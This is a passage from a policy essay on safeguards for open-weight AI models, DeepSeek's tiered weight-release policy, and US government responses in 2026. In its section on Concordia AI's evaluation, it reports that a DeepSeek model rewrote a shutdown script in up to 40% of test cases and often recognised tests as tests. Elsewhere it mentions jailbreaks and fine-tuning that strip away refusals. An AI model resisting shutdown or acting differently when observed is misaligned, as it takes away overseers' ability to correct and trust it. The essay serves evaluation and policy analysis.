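Refusals still have some value after publication. Many people use open-weight models through a host and never modify them, and a refusal may stop someone who is merely curious or impulsive. But a developer can't count on refusals to stop a capable group, and capable groups matter most when an ability is dangerous. Two other kinds of safeguard are meant to work better against them. One keeps the dangerous knowledge out of the model, and the other trains the model so that later changes fail.

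### Filtering the training data

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025), a project of EleutherAI and Britain's AISI. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the full dataset and others on a copy from which they had removed documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. In one version of the filter, they used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a small language model to select which of those to discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

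The team then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens of this text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods could withstand. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is strong evidence for a small model, but 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training data. A well-funded group could train for longer if it found enough suitable text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, which matters more for an agent that can search the web than for a chatbot that relies on memory.

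Filtering is not always as thorough as *Deep Ignorance* might suggest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker, Panickssery and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. This reduced the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, while preserving its useful abilities. The two studies used different filters, models and tests, and the results don't show which of these explains the difference.

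A later paper, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), addresses documents that a filter misses. Shilov, Cloud, Gema and colleagues trained a model on the unwanted material but confined most of what it learned from that material to a reserved group of weights, which they then erased. They tested this on a small model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. When some documents were mislabeled, the method gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the lost biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model. A developer could in principle keep the complete model for vetted customers and publish the version with the reserved weights erased, but nobody has shown that this works on a model the size of GLM-5.3.

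Cyber ability is harder to filter out of training data. A document about making a biological virus more dangerous is fairly easy to recognise, and a model can't work out most of its contents from general knowledge. Exploiting a software flaw depends much more on reading code closely, understanding how memory works and trying things until one succeeds, all of which a good programming model needs anyway. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 17 of 21 tasks, as one would expect if most of the skill comes from programming.

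Moonshot's result isn't a fair test of filtering from the start, however, because K3.1 Pro inherited everything Kimi K3 had already learned and Moonshot filtered only later stages. To imitate *Deep Ignorance*, Moonshot would have had to repeat the initial training of a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Z.ai had even fewer options in August. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and no company could train a new base of that size, test it and add the post-training in two weeks. A developer that wants to filter from the start has to decide to do so months before it knows how dangerous the model will be.

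### Training against tampering

The alternative is to add the protection at the end. Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker during training. Their program repeatedly copied the model, trained the copy to recover a forbidden ability, and measured how much it recovered. It then adjusted the original so the same attack would do worse next time, while a second training goal kept the model's ordinary abilities from collapsing. The resulting safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training, unlike earlier ones.

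This method would suit a company in Z.ai's position because it can be applied to a finished model. But the model learns to resist attacks like the simulated ones, which may leave it vulnerable to others. Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2024) retested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack, sometimes as minor as a different random order for the training data, could defeat safeguards that had looked durable. They warn that such evaluations can easily make a safeguard seem stronger than it is.

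The developer also has to choose a defence before publication, whereas an attacker can study it for as long as necessary and try again after every failure. Filtering the training data is less vulnerable to this because the attacker has to replace missing knowledge rather than uncover a hidden ability.

The two approaches can complement each other. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce a harmful answer. Filtering held up better against further training, and circuit breaking helped when the dangerous information was in the prompt. Counting steps is a rough way to compare defences because the amount of data per step varies, but that variation alone can't explain the gap between hundreds of steps and 10,000.

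### Retraining a model before publishing it

A developer can test what happens if a model's safeguards fail, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained its own model to be as dangerous as it could make it. For biology, OpenAI gave the model web access and rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating a biological threat. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking exercises.

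The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not add substantially to the capabilities people could already download. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

Testing a model after retraining it is more useful than testing its refusals, because it assumes that the refusals will be removed. It also gives a developer a reason not to publish, which a test of the original model may not. But the result depends on the retraining team's skill, and in this case the team worked for the company that wanted to publish. A rival laboratory with better data or more patience might get further.

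The practice had not become routine among Chinese developers by the end of 2026. Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls for this kind of measurement, but reported none in its GLM-5.3 model card. Moonshot came closer with its uncut version of K3.1 Pro, which completed two more tasks than the cut version on Moonshot's own test. That difference roughly indicates how much someone could restore by putting the security data back. It is a minimum, since an attacker who cared only about hacking would add far more security training than Moonshot had removed.

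GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to predict the result of retraining. GLM-5.2, which anyone could download in June, scored 24.4% on ExploitBench. By mid-August Z.ai had raised the score to 54.4% by training the same base model further, a larger gain than it had expected. Most attackers lack Z.ai's training methods and computing power. But a retraining test of GLM-5.2 in June, using the methods Z.ai had then, would probably have missed more than half of what the model could be trained to do by August.

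## DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether to release a model's weights. If a model matches the best closed models in a dangerous area, DeepSeek will keep the weights private unless its own analysis finds that the remaining risk is safely below a set limit. A Chinese model that caught up with the American frontier would probably fall under this rule and might never be available to download. Below that level, DeepSeek's obligations depend on how the model compares with its rivals, so they shrink whenever another company publishes a stronger model.

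It is unclear whether the policy is in force. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, but gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the text or reconsidered the policy. Readers had already saved copies, and several Chinese journalists had described the contents in detail.

### Separate decisions for the service and the weights

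DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that each now needs its own approval. A model can reasonably be approved for one but not the other, because only the hosted version has service-level safeguards.

Both assessments cover four areas of risk. In cyber, DeepSeek looks for the ability to launch large-scale attacks. For chemical and biological weapons, it checks whether the model makes any step easier, from design and acquisition to release. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people whose decisions affect many others.

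Loss of control is the broadest area. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, reports that it means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. It includes deception, self-replication, seeking power, resisting changes to the model's goals, and building or improving AI models without human help. That last ability is also commercially valuable because it would help DeepSeek catch up, so this area could put the company's safety and business interests in direct conflict.

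In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to from one that does deceive them. This distinction is useful for loss of control, where the model's own behaviour is the danger, but much less useful for the misuse of downloaded weights, because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing.

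Before DeepSeek publishes any model, it must also test the model with the service-level safeguards switched off. This test covers the model as people first download it, but not what they could make it do by training it further, which OpenAI tried to measure before it published gpt-oss.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek gives each model a separate tier, L1, L2 or L3, in each of the four areas. It compares the model with the strongest downloadable models and with the leading closed models available through a service. Overall rank doesn't count, because a model with mediocre average scores could still be the most dangerous in a single area.

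| Tier | Ability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The usual safety evaluation, including the test without service-level safeguards |
| L2 | At or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed models | Also a red-line analysis, strict use of safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
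| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a limit on the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. DeepSeek took its five red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For each one, DeepSeek considers where people would run the model, who might misuse it, and what the model would enable them to do. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits.

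For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after the weights are published, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). That favours filtering the training data over adding filters to the service. DeepSeek must consider a staged release but doesn't have to use one.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary. The committee supervises the policy, reviews major changes to it, and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

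DeepSeek also requires the staff who evaluate a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. That separation does not extend to the committee, which includes the people who build and sell the models. If each of the seven teams had one seat, the security team would have one vote in seven.

### An example

Suppose DeepSeek has finished an invented model called Cedar and scores it on a cyber test and a biology test.

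| Area | Cedar | Strongest downloadable rival | Best closed model | Cedar's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 70 | 60 | 85 | L2 |
| Biology | 45 | 50 | 60 | L1 |

Suppose Cedar is also L1 in manipulation and loss of control. If biology were the only concern, DeepSeek could publish the weights after the usual evaluation. But the same weights contain Cedar's biology knowledge and its hacking ability, so DeepSeek can't publish one without the other, and the next step depends on the cyber result.

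DeepSeek now has to carry out a red-line analysis for cyber. Suppose the test without service-level safeguards shows that Cedar can break into small, badly defended networks but fails against well-defended ones, and that the red line is somewhere between the two. DeepSeek might let selected security firms use Cedar for a month and then ask the committee to approve releasing the weights. If the committee agrees, anyone can download them.

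If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can't go ahead with the release. Its options include pausing it, choosing a different version of the model, and removing the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It could still offer Cedar as a hosted service if Cedar passed that separate assessment.

Removing an ability can also change a model's tier. If DeepSeek removed security material from Cedar's training and Cedar's cyber score fell to 58, Cedar would be L1 in every area and would no longer need the committee's approval. A small drop in score might be enough to change a tier. When Moonshot removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on Moonshot's own test went from just above that of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash to just below it. If the tier depended only on that test and that comparison, the model would have dropped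 from at least L2 to L1 and would not have needed the red-line analysis, even though the difference could easily be due to chance.

If Cedar had a cyber score of 85 or more, it would be L3, and DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private unless the analysis showed a safety margin.

### Thresholds that move

Suppose DeepSeek waits, and two rivals publish weights that score 66 and then 72 on the cyber test. Cedar is now L1, although it still scores 70 and is as good at hacking as before. DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

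The thresholds will keep rising as long as companies publish stronger models. In 2026, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on most cyber tests. If that gap persists, a DeepSeek model that is L3 in cyber at completion will be L1 about half a year later. In practice, the tiers mostly stop DeepSeek from being the first to publish a model with a dangerous ability.

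There is a good argument for this policy. Releasing a model adds little risk when people can already download a stronger one, and a company that withheld its own would lose the benefits of openness.

But the argument holds only if attackers can use the stronger model just as easily, and the tiers don't account for size or cost. If DeepSeek made a model that was slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro but ran on a single graphics card, it would be L1 even though far more people could run it.

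The tiers also do little to stop small risks from adding up over many releases, since each release raises the threshold for the next one. DeepSeek has partly anticipated this. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, so a cautious evaluator could object to an L1 model. However, L1 doesn't require the red-line analysis, which is the step that compares a model with an absolute limit. Requiring that analysis at every tier would largely fix the problem, but it would make each release slower and more expensive.

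The definitions can also contradict each other. On Z.ai's August results for CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and the best closed model 83.8%. A new model scoring 84% would have been both L1, because it was below the strongest downloadable model, and L3, because it was above the leading closed ones. On ExploitBench, the best closed models were far ahead of GLM-5.3, so no score could have met both definitions. The tier therefore depends on which tests DeepSeek uses to measure cyber ability, and a company that wanted to release its model's weights would have a reason to prefer some tests over others.

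The L3 threshold also depends on whether DeepSeek counts closed models with restricted access, such as Claude Mythos 5. Counting them would raise the threshold and loosen the policy, since a new model could be stronger without becoming L3. Leaving them out is more cautious, and also more practical, because DeepSeek probably can't test them.

Relative thresholds can also be too strict. If no existing model were very good at manipulation, a new one could be the best in the world at it and still be harmless. It would be rated L3, but the red-line analysis should show that it falls well short of the red line, so DeepSeek could publish the weights.

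### Who checks the decision

DeepSeek writes the red-line analysis, decides whether the margin is wide enough and keeps the record. ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't promise to publish the full analysis for its most capable models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether DeepSeek reached a finding carefully or because it was convenient, and the policy gives nobody outside the company the power to overrule it. 刘 doubts that companies will follow rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with profit. The policy file disappeared within a day, which shows how little binds DeepSeek to the policy.

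Still, DeepSeek had previously told outsiders even less. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao describe an internal assessment whose results, scope and timing the company did not disclose.

The new policy commits DeepSeek to publishing a model card, a document describing the model, with every general-purpose model it releases. The card must confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas it covered, summarise the results (including any from outside evaluators), and give the reasons for the release. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 contained no results for refusals or resistance to misuse. If DeepSeek follows the policy, researchers will at least have stated reasons for each release that they can test and dispute.

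Other parts of the policy will have less effect once the weights are public. DeepSeek promises to follow news and research about its published models and to accept reports of problems, but it can fix a fault only in the next version. It also says its licence and terms of use will cover the harms in the four areas. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lets people use a model for almost anything as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek would have to add restrictions or choose a different licence to cover those harms.

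The policy also constrains DeepSeek little for now. Its strictest rules apply only when a DeepSeek model reaches the frontier in some area, and the evaluation the company commissioned in the autumn suggests that V4 Pro was not close. The policy will not really be tested until DeepSeek has a model that could take the lead and a strong commercial reason to publish it.

### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

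Eight days before the policy appeared, Concordia AI released an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, an updated version of V4 Pro. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

Concordia AI compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's own April predecessor. Its tests covered the same areas as DeepSeek's policy, treating chemistry and biology separately, and were run with and without extra safeguards. It also checked whether test questions might have been in the training data, and read the logs for signs that the model was cheating or had detected that it was being tested.

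In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and the best open-weight models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it outscored experts or other human baselines on some tests and could help with practical problems such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

These results would put the model at L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could publish its weights after the usual evaluation. But Concordia AI warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk", and its other results support this. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra safeguards improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the area, but people who download the weights don't get those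 safeguards. The tiers rank models only by ability, so a model with weak protections can still be L1.

In the most striking result, on loss of control, the model rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without the extra safeguards and in 12% with them. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had already reported in October that a Chinese AI-safety group found DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software. However, Concordia AI found that the model often recognised this kind of test as a test. It might resist shutdown more often or less often in real use, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how often it would do so.

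DeepSeek had no say in Concordia AI's evaluation, but Concordia AI isn't a complete outsider. It co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines and another with Z.ai, whose model was in the comparison. Evaluators that take paid work also usually hope to get more of it. The unflattering shutdown result suggests that none of this softened the findings much.

A bigger limitation is that Concordia AI tested the model by sending it requests and reading its answers, so it didn't measure what someone could do by retraining the weights. If 0813 stands for 13 August, the evaluation appeared three and a half months after that version of the model. An outside test can't inform the decision to release a model's weights unless the developer has the results beforehand, and DeepSeek's tiers don't require such a test.

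### Other Chinese companies

According to a description cited by ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's policy is the first in China to deal specifically with publishing the weights of frontier models. DeepSeek's main rivals had made narrower commitments by early December.

Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the absolute frontier of cyber ability comes closest to a general rule. It covers only one of DeepSeek's four areas and, unlike DeepSeek's L2, sets no conditions for a model that is the strongest available to download but still behind the leading closed models. But Moonshot's statement has no exception for a model with a safety margin, so it is stricter than DeepSeek's policy for models beyond the frontier, if Moonshot keeps to it.

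Z.ai's two-week delay and licence conditions applied only to GLM-5.3, but the framework it wrote with Concordia AI is more general. The framework is looser than DeepSeek's policy when a model matches the closed frontier, because DeepSeek would keep that model's weights private by default. It is stricter when a model is above the frontier, because it calls for an outside audit, while DeepSeek requires only its own record of the margin.

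Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to limit the risks of publishing weights, according to 观察者网. If this works, it could do more than a committee, because the protection would come with every copy. But it addresses only cyber risks, and Moonshot's attempt at the same thing seems to have had a modest effect.

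## The United States government's response

As of December 2026, the United States had no rule that could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights or stop people in other countries from using them. Its binding measures restricted the chips that Chinese developers train on and, in some agencies and states, the use of DeepSeek on government devices. The main proposals that autumn would keep Chinese models out of federal work and the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure.

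| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies | in force since 19 November | data-centre operators | training |
| Review of frontier models before release | finished in August, text unpublished | nobody, since it is voluntary | before release |
| Export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | withdrawn on 30 June | Anthropic | hosting |
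| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices | adopted by mid-2025 | some agencies and states | use |
| No Adversarial AI Act | House bill from June 2025 | federal agencies | purchase and use |
| Bar on Chinese models in federal and high-risk work | proposed on 20 November | agencies, contractors, infrastructure operators | use |
| AI bill of materials | proposed on 20 November | probably sellers of AI products | sale |
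| American open-weight initiative | proposed on 20 November | nobody | publication of American models |

None of these measures applies when a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights. The US government has some leverage at that point because Moonshot and Z.ai upload their weights to Hugging Face, an American company, but an order to take a model down would not affect copies saved elsewhere. The Commerce Department has also put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the company but does not prevent Americans from downloading GLM-5.3.

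### A review that leaves out open weights

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence for developing or publishing a model.

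The order does not mention open weights, and its definition of a covered model would include an open-weight model with strong enough cyber skills. The framework, which officials showed to technology companies on 4 August, introduced the exemption for open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American open-weight models, such as Nvidia's. Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that it would not apply to any open-weight models. On either account, Moonshot or Z.ai can publish a model without first showing it to the US government.

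These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the framework's text is still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had not been published as of 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The exemption for open-weight models may be temporary. China's state news agency Xinhua, citing American reports, wrote that these models could face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

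I think the exemption is backwards. A month of testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. The exemption did little harm in 2026 because the best American open-weight models were far behind, but that would change if the United States built the near-frontier open models that many in Washington now want.

The secrecy is also a problem for smaller companies, because a developer that hasn't seen the rules can't tell how close its next model is to the threshold. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the text published.

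### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government can remove a closed model from the market within hours, as it showed in June. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter.

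The order used export controls, which can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as a "deemed export".

The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company had reviewed a demonstration that used the technique to find a few minor software flaws, all already known. It wrote that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the technique was more serious than Anthropic thought.

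Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 was due back the next day after a 19-day absence. Under the terms reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

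The episode supports an argument for open weights, because it showed that a business that builds on a closed American model can lose it overnight for reasons that neither the business nor the developer controls. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and concluded that the European Union needed its own AI. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, in the middle of the shutdown. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable 5, but a letter from the Commerce Department could not have stopped copies already running on customers' machines.

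*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that the American companies Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argued for open weights on other grounds, namely competition and cyber defence. The argument that access to open weights cannot be withdrawn applies fully only to organisations that can run a large model themselves. Most users of Kimi K3 rely on a hosting company, and a government could order a host within its reach to stop, though users could then move to another of the eleven hosts.

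The same power would have been very valuable if criminals had been using Fable 5 to break into hospitals. Its value depends on how well officials use it, and their first use is not encouraging if, as Anthropic says, it was a response to a jailbreak that found a few minor flaws.

### Chinese models inside American products

On 20 November, Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) states that the inquiry began in April and also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap Chinese ones.

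The committees used three companies as case studies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the rental platform Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

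The food-delivery company DoorDash gave the most detailed account. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had put 25 families of Chinese models into use, spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. Those minimums total $125,000, but the cost of running a free model is a poor measure of how much a company relies on it. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything.

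The chairmen rely on download counts and rankings as evidence about the wider market. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use because an automated system may fetch the same file many times, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. The case studies show that some large companies depend on Chinese models for everyday work, but they don't show how many companies do.

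The chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison. The company told the committees it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, although replacing one model built into a larger system might take six months. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer changes the terms for later versions, so these companies depend on China mainly for improvements.

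Chinese models can be harder to find than radio equipment. An inspector can see a radio on a mast, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that a company can adapt and rename a model and sell it inside another product without disclosing its origin. Composer 2 is an example.

### The security risks the chairmen name

The committees accept that running a Chinese model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Their remaining concerns are about the model's behavior. They cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Ordinary tests could easily miss this fault because testers would have to think to include the right topic. Insecure code puts customers at risk whether or not the fault is deliberate, and it could be accidental, since training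 a model to avoid a subject might also damage its answers to requests that merely mention it.

The chairmen also worry about what other people do with the models. They report that someone reduced the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. They also describe attacks in South Korea that breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. They cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

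If those reports are right, the attacks are stronger evidence of harm than most of what people offered in the August debate over GLM-5.3. But they do not show how much the model contributed, because a skilled group might have broken into the same banks with a different model, or with ordinary tools and more time.

In the foreword, the chairmen reject the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example is the five-month lag between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. That lag falls within the range that other cyber tests had found, so it hardly shows a collapse of the gap. But the chairmen are right to object to "safely", because by the autumn a model five or six months behind the frontier could build a complete attack by itself.

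The chairmen give two further reasons for treating the models as instruments of the Chinese state. A tender in July for a Chinese military cyber training centre required DeepSeek, and a separate military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The chairmen also cite an advisory of 8 September in which the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Military use of a freely available model is weak evidence about its safety for anyone else, since any army can download it. The advisory is more relevant to how the developers caught up than to how their models will behave when a company such as Airbnb uses them.

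### What the chairmen propose

The report makes twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026) lists the main ones in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article for The Record. Under these, the government would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, test Chinese models systematically, and support an American open-weight initiative. It would also set a standard for recording where a model came from and create an "AI bill of materials", like the ingredients list on a food packet. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover the government's own systems, with a narrow process for waivers.

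A ban on using Chinese models would be hard to enforce without a bill of materials that names each product's base model. If a federal contractor's programmers had used Composer 2 before anyone identified its Chinese base, the contractor would have broken the rule without knowing it, and an inspector who asked for a list of suppliers would have found an American company. A bill of materials would fix this if sellers filled it in honestly. It is less clear how the rule would treat a model that an American company had trained heavily on top of a Chinese base, or one trained on a Chinese model's answers.

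The case-study companies could probably continue much as before, because food delivery and holiday-home booking are not federal work and the proposals Smalley lists do not include a general ban on private use. The proposals would mostly affect technology suppliers, because a company that sells to both government and private customers may find it simpler to drop Chinese models than to maintain two versions of its product.

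### Bills, device bans and the states

Moolenaar had already proposed a bar on federal use in June 2025, when he and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on his committee, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. MeriTalk reported that the bill would stop agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China's ruling party and other foreign adversaries without prior approval. According to AP, it had exceptions for research and counterterrorism and required the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a body that deals with risks in government purchasing, to identify the systems it covered. Some agencies and several states had already banned DeepSeek on government devices. The chairmen were still asking for a federal bar in November 2026, which suggests that these separate bans had left large gaps.

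A device ban is also poorly suited to open-weight models. It works against the DeepSeek app, which sends whatever a user types to the company, but an official might still use an ordinary website to reach a DeepSeek model running under another name on an American supplier's servers.

House appropriators took a more modest approach in a draft spending bill for the 2027 financial year. It would require the State Department to assess China's AI progress and compare it with American systems within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the South China Morning Post reported. The draft calls for "independent, publicly available benchmarks" to measure progress towards AI that conducts research and improves itself. If that means tests with public questions, the department would be using the kind on which open-weight models look closest to the frontier.

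Other proposals concern AI safety in general. Gao mentions a bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House and AI safety bills in states including California and New York. Anthropic wants mandatory testing and supports giving the government power to block high-risk models. Such a law could bind American developers and anyone who hosts a model in the United States, but it could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights. The most capable downloadable models might therefore be the least regulated.

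### What a ban on use would and would not prevent

An agency or power company that refuses Chinese models avoids the risk of hidden flaws in them and does not depend on Chinese developers for updates. This is a sensible precaution where a failure would be serious and a good alternative exists. Nobody knows how common such flaws are, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It also depends on which model replaces the Chinese one, since American models have faults too.

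The ban would not have protected the South Korean banks. Their attacker needed a copy of the weights and a computer, and would not have been working under an American federal contract. An attacker inside the United States is already breaking the law by hacking and has no reason to obey a rule about software. Chip restrictions can slow the next model but have no effect on models already published, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

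The less-noticed parts of Executive Order 14409 are more useful here. Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse to look for software flaws and coordinate repairs, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI-based defences, including frontier models where appropriate. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who hack with AI. Repairs protect a hospital regardless of which model an attacker uses or where the attacker is, while prosecution works only on people the authorities can identify and arrest.

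An American open-weight initiative would reduce dependence on China, but it could make misuse easier. To win customers from Qwen and Kimi, the new models would have to be at least as good, and attackers could download them too. They would add little risk if they only matched Chinese models that were already public, but if they were better, the United States would be supplying the strongest hacking model that anyone could download. The current framework would not require its developer to show it to the government before release, so supporters of the initiative have good reason to want that exemption removed.

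### The arguments against restricting use

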